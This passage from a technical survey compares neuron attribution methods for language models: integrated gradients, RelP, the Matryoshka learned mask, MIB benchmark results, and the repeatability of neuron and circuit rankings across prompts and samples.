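These results bear on neuron rankings only indirectly, because the answer keys cover attention heads, MLP blocks and the connections between them. SIIT constrains the output of a whole MLP block but not how the computation is divided among its neurons, so two models could divide it differently and both match the program perfectly. Neurons in an idle block should rank low, but they might not, because two of them could cancel out, like the components that output $x$ and $-x$. Each would then have an effect when ablated alone, although the block as a whole has none.

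Gupta and colleagues also caution that their models are very small and that each performs only one task, whereas a language model performs many at once. They regard the benchmark as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not be reliable on large ones. But SIIT may have caused the tiny gradients, so a gradient method could fail on these models and still work on an ordinary one.

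Compiled models could provide ground truth for neurons, because a researcher could work out what every hidden neuron does. Tracr builds each MLP block from a fixed recipe. The block is a lookup table for categories, while for numbers its first layer sorts the input into narrow ranges and its second layer assigns an output to each range. Lindner and colleagues propose testing gradient-based attribution on compiled models, but they do not run such a test. The test would also be easier than one on a realistic model, since each neuron in a compiled model has a single, separate job.

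Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to create models whose neurons each serve several tasks. They wrote four small programs that check whether brackets balance, check whether there are more opening than closing brackets, remove consecutive duplicates, and remove every token that has appeared before. They then used SIIT to train several of the programs into one transformer, with a token at the start of the input to indicate the task. The circuits use different attention heads but pass through the same MLP blocks. They could have assigned the tasks to particular neurons, but they wanted sharing to develop naturally during training. They did not have time to check whether it did. The ground truth therefore specifies which blocks the tasks share, but not which neurons, if any.

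Arora and colleagues come closer to a fine-grained answer key in an appendix to *Matryoshka Attribution*, although the key covers weights instead of neurons. They follow a design by Olah and colleagues in which a small network learns a known rule with 128 inputs and 128 outputs:

$$y=\text{ReLU}(Ax-0.1)$$

The matrix $A$ connects inputs to outputs only within eight groups of 16, so at most 2,048 of its 16,384 entries can be non-zero. The network must compress the 128 inputs into 16 numbers before computing the outputs. Multiplying its two weight matrices gives an effective weight from every input to every output. Because the inputs share dimensions, many effective weights are interference, connecting inputs and outputs that are unrelated in the rule. A good ranking should put the weights that correspond to non-zero entries of $A$ first.

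A version of integrated gradients without fixed steps was best at finding those weights, but on the same network, Arora and colleagues' own learned mask, trained with the Adam optimiser, did best when they kept only the top-ranked weights and measured the network's error. Removing some of the weights even brought the error below the full network's. The mask had ranked the interference weights by how much they happened to help, which improves performance but doesn't help recover the known rule.

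## How the methods compare in language models

Models with known circuits rarely provide ground truth for individual neurons, so researchers mostly use ablation to compare neuron rankings in ordinary language models. Several of the largest comparisons use Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 at each token position.

### RelP and integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement

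Many interpretability researchers study the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Circuits made of these features had seemed to need far fewer units than circuits made of neurons. In their January 2026 study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues tested whether this difference came from the neurons themselves or from how researchers had defined and scored them.

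They used four kinds of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which Llama should prefer "have" to "has". For each kind, they computed scores on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, then tested the rankings on 40 more pairs. They used mean ablation to measure each circuit's faithfulness and completeness. They define completeness as the share of the behaviour that remains after ablating the circuit, which is unrelated to the completeness of conductance scores. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

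Earlier studies often treated an MLP block's outputs as its neurons, rather than the hidden activations that the block projects down to produce them. With integrated gradients, circuits made of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. RelP closed this gap. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of those at a single position, gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also took only one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients.

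Arora and colleagues also scored the neurons without the contrasting sentences, using zero as the reference activation. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, whether they tested the circuits with mean or zero ablation. The result is therefore fairly robust for subject–verb agreement, but this is a narrow test with very regular sentences.

RelP's advantage is less clear on MIB. When Arora and colleagues used it to rank connections between Llama's attention heads and MLP blocks, its average CMD was 0.08, the same as for plain attribution patching and slightly better than the 0.10 for integrated gradients. *Matryoshka Attribution* (September 2026), by a different team led by Arora, ranked the heads and blocks themselves in four models and reported an average CPR of 0.72 for RelP, against 1.30 for integrated gradients with ten steps.

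One possible reason is that RelP holds attention weights constant, so a unit gets no credit for changing which words an attention head reads from. Letting the gradient pass through those weights raised the CPR on GPT-2's IOI task from 0.25, which is chance, to 1.41, but lowered it on Llama's IOI task from 1.11 to 0.41, so this can't be the whole explanation.

### A mask trained at every circuit size

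Matryoshka Attribution is a learned mask, named after Russian nesting dolls because each circuit it produces contains all the smaller ones. Older masks fit a circuit of one size, and a researcher who wants another size has to train another mask. This method trains a single ranking to work at every size. All scores start at zero, and training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a circuit size $k$ at random, from 1 to one less than the number of units.
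2. Draw an original prompt and a contrasting prompt.
3. Convert each unit's score $s_i$ into a mask weight between 0 and 1.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, blending each unit's activation with its activation on the contrasting prompt. The mask weight is the share that comes from the original run.
5. Adjust the scores so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

The conversion in step 3 is

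$$\alpha_i=\sigma(s_i+c_k),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where the constant $c_k$ is the same for every unit and makes the weights add up to $k$. Suppose three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2. For $k=1$, the constant is about −1.11 and the weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. For $k=2$, it is about 1.11 and the weights are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with $k$, and the order of the units stays the same. Since $k$ fixes the total, the method doesn't need the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ that other masks use. After training, the researcher sorts the scores and tests circuits in which each unit is either fully intact or fully ablated.

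The gradient shows what the scores learn from. If $F$ is the output, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i}=\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)\,(g_i-\bar g)$$

where $g_i$ is the unit's gradient × activation in the partly ablated network and $\bar g$ is a weighted average over all units. The factor $\alpha_i(1-\alpha_i)$ is largest when the weight is one half, so training concentrates on units at the border between kept and ablated. Subtracting the average means that a unit rises in the ranking only by helping more than the others do.

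Measuring $g_i$ in a partly ablated network helps when units are redundant. In the example with two signals whose sum is capped at 1, both units have zero gradient when intact. If the mask weakens each to 0.4, the sum falls to 0.8, below the cap, and both gradients become nonzero. Integrated gradients also measures gradients in such weakened states, but it weakens everything together. As the Matryoshka scores diverge, the Matryoshka method tests each unit alongside the units that currently rank highest.

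### Scores on MIB and on single neurons

On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, Matryoshka Attribution had an average CPR of 5.6 for ranking connections, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. Its circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does.

The method's lead depends heavily on the measure. On MIB's public validation data, its average CPR for connections was 6.59, compared with 1.61 for integrated gradients with ten steps. But its average compactness, which excludes the size of the margin and gives more weight to small circuits, was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.94. For heads and blocks, its average CPR was 2.06 compared with 1.30, while the two methods' compactness was almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.47.

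Arora and colleagues also extended the benchmark to single MLP neurons, scoring each one separately at each token. They ran it on Llama 3.1 8B with counterfactual ablation and eight tasks. Four are the agreement tasks from the January study, and the other four involve adding numbers or counting forward through hours, weekdays or months. The table gives averages over the eight tasks.

| Method, ranking MLP neurons | CPR | Compactness |
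|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, all sizes equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small sizes more likely | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Sigmoid mask with a sparsity penalty | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Hard Concrete mask | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| AttnLRP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × activation | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Integrated gradients ranks near the bottom on CPR but near the top on compactness. A version of Matryoshka Attribution that draws small sizes more often is 0.02 better on compactness, but its CPR is more than a third lower than the standard version's. The two methods are therefore nearly equal for finding a small set of neurons that gives the right answer, but Matryoshka Attribution is clearly better for finding neurons that push the model towards that answer as hard as possible.

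The results also depend on the task. Gradient × activation had an average compactness of 0.62 on agreement but only 0.34 on arithmetic, while integrated gradients fell from 0.68 to 0.52. A comparison that used only agreement would have made gradient × activation, the gradient score that needs the least compute, look almost as good as the alternatives.

This comparison doesn't include RelP. The most similar method in the table is AttnLRP, which uses similar rules but also passes credit through the attention weights. On the four agreement tasks, AttnLRP had an average compactness of 0.65, slightly below integrated gradients. This doesn't refute the January result, because the two studies used different methods, replacement values and measures. Even their versions of integrated gradients differed, since the January study moved the activations themselves along a straight line, while the September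 study moved the input. A direct test of RelP against Matryoshka Attribution on neurons would be more informative than either study alone.

### Training on what the benchmark measures

Matryoshka Attribution is trained to raise a logit difference while units outside a random circuit take values from a contrasting prompt. CPR measures almost the same thing, which gives the method an advantage over gradient scores. The test prompts are new, so a high score does not come from memorising prompts.

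Arora and colleagues showed how much the training objective matters by training the method with five objectives to rank heads and blocks on ten tasks. With the logit difference as the objective, the average CPR was 1.67. When the method was trained to reproduce the full model's output probabilities, CPR fell to 0.98, close to the value for exact agreement and below the 1.17 of integrated gradients. Compactness was 0.52 with both objectives, against 0.50 for integrated gradients. The choice of objective therefore explains the method's large lead on CPR but not its small lead on compactness.

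The direction of ablation has a similar effect, so a ranking trained for insertion is not necessarily the best one for deletion. By default, training ablates the units outside the circuit, as MIB does. When training ablated the top-ranked units instead, results were worse on MIB's measures but better when Arora and colleagues also ablated the top-ranked units in the test.

Arora and colleagues see training directly on the goal as an advantage. They cite Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that attribution methods with certain standard properties, including completeness, can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes. Bilodeau and colleagues suggested optimising for the task directly. That is a good reason to use the method to find a circuit that produces an answer, but it doesn't make a high CPR independent evidence that the method found what the intact model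 relies on.

The transfer tests provide some evidence that the method finds components Llama uses on more than one set of prompts. Arora and colleagues took the ranking of heads and blocks learned on one task and tested it on every other task. The rankings transferred well between some related tasks. For example, the rankings for subtraction, addition and counting months all put the same two attention heads near the top, and earlier research had also linked these heads to arithmetic.

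These tests answer only part of the objection, because they apply the ranking to new tasks but use the same kind of ablation and a closely related measure. Transfer also worked best between tasks whose scores were already correlated, as expected, since similar rankings should produce similar circuits. The tests cover heads and blocks, not neurons, and the published comparison does not include how well rankings from integrated gradients transfer.

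A more independent check is whether the methods find neurons already known to compute the answers. In a separate 2026 study, Feucht and colleagues had identified such neurons in layer 18 of Llama for the four arithmetic tasks. They located the directions in which the layer writes the answer, rather than ranking neurons with an attribution score. Matryoshka Attribution ranked these neurons very highly, with recall at least as good as that of integrated gradients. The other two masks did no better than chance at finding them. A method can therefore miss these neurons and still have a high CPR, as the sigmoid mask did with a CPR more than three times that of integrated gradients.

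Matryoshka Attribution itself passes this check only with the right training settings. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, divides each gradient by its recent typical size plus a small constant $\epsilon$. On the first step, the change in a score is proportional to

$$\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, gradients of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-6}$ produce almost equal changes, so neurons with negligible effects change almost as much as important ones. With an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-2}$, the larger gradient produces a change about 900 times as large as the smaller one does. Arora and colleagues needed the larger $\epsilon$ for neurons because recall of the known neurons stayed at chance with the usual value.

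Learned masks did best at finding injected memories, so their failure here is surprising. But the tasks are very different, since INJ stores one sentence in scattered output vectors, while the arithmetic neurons belong to a mechanism that Llama uses on many prompts. The experiments also used different mask settings. Neither experiment shows that masks are generally better or worse than gradients at locating neurons.

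### Where the weaker methods go wrong

On MIB, the methods mostly agree about attention heads and disagree about MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the Matryoshka ranking of components and each of the others. AttnLRP, the other masks, exact ablation and a variant of integrated gradients all gave similar rankings. The gradient methods with poor CPRs agreed with them on heads but ranked the MLP blocks differently. Disagreement with the Matryoshka ranking doesn't by itself show which ranking is wrong, but these gradient methods were also worse at finding circuits. Neurons sit inside MLP blocks, so this is a reason for caution when using the same scores on neurons, although ranking whole blocks is a different problem from ranking the neurons within one.

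The methods still disagree about some heads. Matryoshka Attribution, the other masks and AttnLRP all give a high rank to one head in the published IOI circuit for GPT-2, but integrated gradients and exact ablation rank it among the lowest. Self-repair could explain the exact ablation result, but Arora and colleagues did not test this.

Integrated gradients performs poorly or well depending on how many steps it takes along the path. For heads and blocks, its average CPR was 0.82 with five steps, 1.30 with ten and 1.29 with thirty. On the IOI task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, its CPR rose from 0.25 to 1.37 when the number of steps doubled. Conductance with five steps averaged 0.83, almost the same as integrated gradients with five. In these models, taking enough steps mattered much more than the choice between the two formulas. Expected gradients, a variant that uses one randomly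 chosen point on the path for each pair of prompts, did as well as integrated gradients with ten steps but needed only one backward pass per pair.

Exact ablation was slow, taking between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, and its rankings were no better. Ablating one component at a time gave an average CPR of about 1.1. Restoring one component at a time, with all the others ablated, gave about 0.3, which is no better than a random order. A single component usually has no effect when the rest of its circuit is missing.

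### Eight scoring rules over a million prompts

The comparisons described so far use a few tasks that researchers chose in advance. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared eight scores that take little compute, using ordinary text from the web, Wikipedia and mathematical documents. For each of a million prompts, they scored Llama's neurons at the last token and kept the top five in each layer. They then linked neurons that often appeared together and used a clustering algorithm to divide them into groups of 2 to 128.

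A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of one or more layers, all using zero ablation:

- Ablating the group changes the predicted probabilities substantially.
- Ablating nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers does too.
- Ablating nearly all of them except the group changes the probabilities very little.

"Nearly all" leaves out a few neurons that score highly on a large share of prompts. A change counted as substantial if the Kullback–Leibler divergence was at least 0.7, and as small if it was at most 0.2. The table gives the share of 852,263 prompts that each score's first 10,000 groups explained.

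| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
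| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

Using the gradient makes the largest difference, and multiplying it by the activation adds a smaller but clear improvement. The choice of output matters less. Accounting for the length of a neuron's output vector, as Chang and colleagues did, barely improves on activation alone.

This agrees with the poor results of activation scores in image networks, but the comparison is incomplete because Shilov and colleagues did not include integrated gradients, RelP or learned masks. Their best score, activation × gradient, also has an advantage because it estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which is what the tests do. A score can also do well only if the clustering step turns its top neurons into useful groups. Even with the best score, about nine in ten prompts remained unexplained.

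Gradient × activation also found most of the known arithmetic neurons. When Shilov and colleagues averaged its absolute value over 256 prompts per task, the top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. A random 40 would contain less than one on average. Yet the same kind of score had poor compactness on these tasks when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons from all layers and positions together. The two studies used different reference activations, but the results may also differ partly because neurons are easier to compare within a layer than across layers, as Molchanov and colleagues found for image networks.

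### Controls matched by layer

Top-ranked neurons are spread unevenly through a model. When Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neurons at "secretaries" were in layers 12 to 25, and those at "cars" were in layers 18 to 31. A random selection from all 32 layers would draw more than a third of its neurons from layers 0 to 11, which contained none of these high-scoring neurons. If removing the top-ranked neurons did more damage than removing the random ones, the difference could be partly due to depth. A fair control has as many neurons in each layer as the top-ranked set does, and as many at each position if the ranking treats positions separately.

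The best layers for control neurons also vary with the behaviour. Shilov and colleagues found that groups involved in retrieval and computation were most concentrated around layers 17 to 22. Groups that complete split words were most concentrated in layer 0, and groups that suppress a particular word were most concentrated in the last layers they examined. One fixed set of control neurons would therefore suit only some behaviours.

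Their shuffled groups are a control of this kind. They took the groups found with activation × gradient and exchanged neurons between groups within each layer. Each group kept its size and layers, and each neuron appeared as often as before, but the combinations were arbitrary. Coverage fell from 9.94% to 2.91%, so most of the original coverage depended on which neurons were grouped together. The activation scores fell slightly below this control, but that doesn't mean they were worse than choosing neurons at random. The control is demanding because it still uses neurons that a good score selected.

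### Necessary groups and replaceable neurons

One group that Shilov and colleagues found has six neurons, in six layers, and makes Llama choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", ablating the six changed the predictions by a median divergence of 4.99, whereas ablating six random neurons usually changed them very little. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that score highly on many prompts, and ablating the other 86,006 in those layers gave a median divergence of only 0.053. The group is also highly specific to "an", which ended 99.7% of the 20,339 prompts on which the full group passed all three tests.

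However, no single neuron in the group is necessary. Shilov and colleagues kept only the six and the four others in those layers, then tried every combination of the six on 100 prompts. With all six present, the average divergence was 0.06, and removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07. With none of the six, it was 4.56, and adding back only the strongest neuron lowered it to 0.68. The others could replace that neuron when it alone was removed, but removing it with one particular partner raised the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third neuron as well raised it to 2.20.

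All six neurons would have leave-one-out effects close to zero in this setting, like the backups in the toy network. Other groups are less redundant. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A neuron can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Shilov and colleagues found 17 neurons that were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts, and they excluded these from every group. When Arora and colleagues traced circuits with RelP in the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, they also removed 12 neurons by hand because these appeared for every task and at many positions. Three of the four such neurons in the layers of the "an" group are on both lists. These neurons may belong near the top of a ranking, since zeroing them can do serious damage, but they reveal little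 about how the model performs any particular task.

Arora and colleagues examined the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" RelP picked out 257 neurons. They chose 23 of these with relevant descriptions, sorted them into six clusters, and multiplied each cluster's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six clusters, usually in the way the cluster's description suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state. These results show that some of RelP's top neurons have specific effects, but Arora and colleagues chose the 23 by hand and did not repeat the experiment with neurons from another attribution method.

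## Whether rankings repeat across prompts, samples and methods

A benchmark scores the ranking that a method produced from one set of prompts. If another set of prompts for the same task gives a very different ranking, at least one of the two does not describe how the model generally does the task. Researchers can compare the rankings without any ground truth. A consistent ranking can still be wrong, though. For example, sorting neurons by their position in the weight matrix gives the same order every time.

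### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A common check is split-half agreement. The researcher divides the prompts at random into two halves, ranks the units by their average score in each half, and compares the two rankings. Spearman's correlation compares the full rankings, while top-$k$ overlap is the share of the top $k$ units that appear in both. Many papers instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared units by the number that appear in either top-$k$ list. Two top-50 lists with 44 units in common have an overlap of 44/50, or 0.88, but a Jaccard index of 44/56, or 0.79.

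Spearman's correlation and top-k overlap can give opposite verdicts. The table compares a ranking of 1,000 units with two altered copies of itself.

| Altered copy | Spearman | Shared units in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same top 50, other 950 shuffled | about 0.14 | 50 |
| Top 50 swapped with the next 50 | 0.9985 | 0 |

Both correlations follow from the formula

$$\rho_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

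where $N$ is the number of units and $d$ is the difference between a unit's two ranks. In the first copy, $d$ is zero for the top 50, but the shuffled units add so much to the sum that the correlation almost disappears. With 100,000 units and the same top 50, it would be about 0.0015. In the second copy, 100 units each move by only 50 places, which hardly affects the sum. A researcher who wants a few neurons to edit needs the top of the ranking to repeat, while one who wants to prune half the network needs the middle to repeat as well.

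Poor repeatability also limits how accurate a score can be. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers, uses two standard formulas for this. The Spearman–Brown formula, given here in its general form, estimates the reliability of an average of $n$ measurements from the correlation $r$ between single ones. The other formula shows how noise weakens a correlation between two scores with reliabilities $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$:

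$$r_n=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r},\qquad r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1\rho_2}$$

A split-half correlation of 0.059 gives the full dataset ($n=2$) a reliability of 0.11. A score with that reliability could not correlate with the truth above $\sqrt{0.11}$, or 0.33, even if the truth were measured without error. Both calculations assume independent random errors and Pearson's correlation, so they are only approximate for ranks.

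### Repeatable rankings that fail ablation

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared repeatability with the results of ablation. They ranked the rows of the weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. Each row computes one output number, so zeroing it silences one unit. They measured how well a ranking from eight text samples matched one from 128, then zeroed the lowest 30% of rows in the 128-sample ranking. Perplexity, which rises as a model's predictions get worse, should stay low if those rows are dispensable.

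| Score | Spearman, 8 samples against 128 | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size × activation size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830.4 |

The two most repeatable scores did the most damage. They measure properties that vary little between texts, but neither accounts for what happens downstream of the row. (The eight samples were among the 128, which raises all four correlations somewhat.) *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a similar case in Gemma 3 12B, where the circuits for open-ended judgement tasks repeated across halves of the data but had a faithfulness near zero.

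### Single neurons below the numerical floor

Some effects are too small to rank. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. The main neuron test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 250,880 MLP neurons. Mishra ablated neurons in groups of size $G$ and measured the change in the model's loss on its reasoning about school mathematics problems. The correlations therefore compare rankings of groups.

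| $G$ | Split-half Spearman |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

A sham change about the size of a rounding error moved the loss by $1.0\times10^{-4}$, which Mishra took as the measurement floor. The median effect of ablating one neuron was $2.4\times10^{-5}$, about a quarter of that floor, so the ranking of single neurons was mostly noise. The correlation for groups of $G=30$ neurons is weak evidence of repeatability, since the correlation at $G=3$ is just as far from zero but negative. At $G=100$ the ranking of groups clearly repeats, but it does not show which neurons within a group matter.

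Mishra attributes the problem to cancellation between neurons. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons, the single-neuron effects had a negative sum, but ablating the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases. Real interactions between neurons could cause this, but so could a small systematic error in each single-neuron measurement, which would add up over 100 measurements. A negative sum in all 50 groups looks more like a shared bias than chance.

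The top of the neuron ranking was still informative. Ablating the top 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups of up to 10% raised it by 0.007 to 0.085. This resembles the first altered copy in the example, where the top of the ranking is informative and the rest is close to random. The neuron results come from one model family and one kind of task.

Mishra's results for attention heads show why a ranking may be unreliable even when the same head always comes first. When heads were scored by their effect on the final answer, one head in the same model held 97% of the total importance and ranked first in all five samples of prompts. But the answer had already appeared in the model's reasoning, so the other heads had almost no measurable effect and their order was nearly arbitrary. Pruning 40 of the 336 heads by this ranking left accuracy 27.6 percentage points lower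 than pruning by each head's effect on the reasoning.

### Repetition loops and subject–verb agreement

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found that neuron rankings repeated very poorly across responses. When listing facts, such as the episodes of a television series, the Gemma 4 models sometimes repeat one phrase or entry until they run out of space. The researchers scored the neurons in one layer by gradient × activation, using the probability of the repeated token as the output, and compared the rankings from six looping responses per model.

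| Model | Same prompt: Spearman | Same prompt: top-100 overlap | Different prompts: Spearman | Different prompts: top-100 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.056 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.198 |

Most of the top 100 also changed, unlike in the first altered copy. The overlaps are still far above chance, since two random lists of 100 neurons from a layer of E4B would share about one. In the larger model, rankings from two responses to the same prompt agreed no better than rankings from responses to different prompts, so the prompt's wording was not the main source of variation.

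These unstable rankings still helped find neurons worth editing. Lazaridis and colleagues used the rankings only to suggest candidates, and selected the final neurons by testing edits on complete responses. Zeroing three of E4B's 430,080 neurons cut the number of looping responses from 14 of 128 to 2 on the prompts used to choose the neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the edit also did better than zeroing random neurons in the same layer.

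In the 31B model, zeroing 10 to 33 neurons that ranked highly on both of two prompts only reduced the number of loops in 64 responses from 13 to between 9 and 11. Zeroing all the neurons that ranked highly on at least one of the prompts, 1,062 in all, removed every loop. That set was much larger, so the comparison does not show that neurons shared between prompts are less important.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) report much closer agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They used RelP and integrated gradients to rank the neurons that make Pythia-1B choose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". The two rankings shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and the 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both.

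Unlike the loop results, this figure compares two methods that Yao and colleagues applied to the same 400 sentence pairs. Any peculiarity of those sentences could affect both rankings in the same way, so the overlap does not show that new sentences would give the same top 50. Better evidence for the 18 neurons is that interventions on the circuit also worked on other sentence structures and on sentences from Wikipedia.

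Averaging could explain much of the contrast. If each response to a prompt gave the same underlying scores plus independent noise, and single responses correlated at 0.056, averaging 68 responses would give a reliability of 0.8, and averaging 400 would give 0.96. For different prompts in E4B, where the correlation was 0.007, reaching 0.8 would take nearly 570. *RACE* (2026) measured the effect of averaging directly by ranking a Qwen3 model's neurons on programming problems. The top 1% from 10 problems had a Jaccard index of 0.58 with the top 1% from all 378. The index rose to 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.92 with 300. The last figure is high partly because the 300 problems make up most of the full set.

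The task probably matters too. Every agreement pair tests the same kind of choice, while different responses can get stuck on different words. Averaging across responses would then mix several rankings instead of removing noise from one.

Agreement also depends heavily on how much of the ranking is compared. When Yao and colleagues let RelP's gradient pass through later MLP blocks, 42 of the top 50 neurons (84%) stayed the same, but only 356 of the top 1,024 (35%) did.

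Model size is a weaker explanation. The 31B model's rankings repeated better than the smaller E4B's, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found less stable circuits in Llama 3.2 1B than in the smaller GPT-2. No experiment has varied size, task, averaging and list length separately.

### Noise and real differences between prompts

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much the effect of a single connection varies between prompts. In GPT-2, the standard deviation was often about half the mean for exact ablation and often exceeded the mean for attribution patching. If a score's standard deviation is $c$ times its mean, averaging over $n$ independent prompts leaves a relative error of about $c/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 prompts, that is 5% for $c=0.5$ and 10% for $c=1$, so attribution patching would need four times as many prompts to be as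 precise as exact ablation. Connections whose scores differ by less than the error can easily swap ranks.

To test whole circuits, the researchers drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit using each. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 when the original prompts are redrawn with repeats.

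The Jaccard index can make agreement look especially poor when circuits are small and differ in size. In one comparison on Llama, changing how the method averaged scores and replaced activations lowered the index to 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections, so an index of 0.086 means they shared three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36. The two circuits reproduced the model's answers about equally well, with error rates of 19% and 20%.

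Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the variation by scoring connections with conductance. The usual method multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient along the path, which can put connections in the wrong order. For example, suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the output is the sum of two branches. One branch has activation $y=x^2$ and contributes $y^2$, and the other has activation $z=x$ and contributes $0.8z$. Their contributions change by 1 and 0.8, and conductance gives exactly those scores. The usual method gives the first branch

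$$(1-0)\int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha=\frac{2}{3}$$

and therefore ranks it below the second.

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always orders separate branches correctly by the size of their effects. Across separate samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much as those found with the usual method. The proof does not fully explain this result, because an error that was the same in every sample would not reduce this overlap.

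They also found differences that more data would not remove. When they extracted circuits from GPT-2 for single agreement sentences, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An average over both groups may describe neither, even if it comes out the same on every sample with the same mix of templates.

But different circuits do not always mean different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The prompts used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed set. Repeated extractions for the same range had an average Jaccard index of 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Circuits for different ranges overlapped only 0.013 to 0.032 less. Connections that appeared for only one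 range improved performance on the other ranges almost as much as on that range. Keeping the connections that most of the repeated runs selected raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

Neurons can be interchangeable in the same way. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used a linear classifier to select neurons in Gemma 3 4B that indicate whether an answer is made up. Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron. A classifier that keeps only a few neurons may keep either neuron in such a pair, depending on the sample. Across resamples of the data, the selected sets overlapped only partly, with average Jaccard indices of 0.45 to 0.69.

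### Voting between methods

When no ground truth is available, agreement between methods might serve as a substitute. Fan and colleagues measure it with two scores. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard index between one method's top neurons and those of each other method. NeuronVote first combines the rankings by a Borda count, which gives a neuron more points the higher a method ranks it. A method's score is then the Jaccard index between its list and the combined one.

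The study compared six ways of ranking neurons for properties such as parts of speech. Three train linear classifiers that differ in how they penalise large weights. Lasso concentrates weight on a few neurons, ridge spreads it across correlated neurons, and elastic net combines the two. IoU measures how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the property. The table gives averages for BERT over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

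| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues report that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons, but that figure applies to particular pairs, such as Probeless and elastic net in BERT's first layer. The vote's ranking of methods partly matches the results of Antverg and Belinkov's interventions, in which Probeless usually did best and Gaussian worst. It differs from the result of Fan and colleagues' own classifier test, in which ridge came first.

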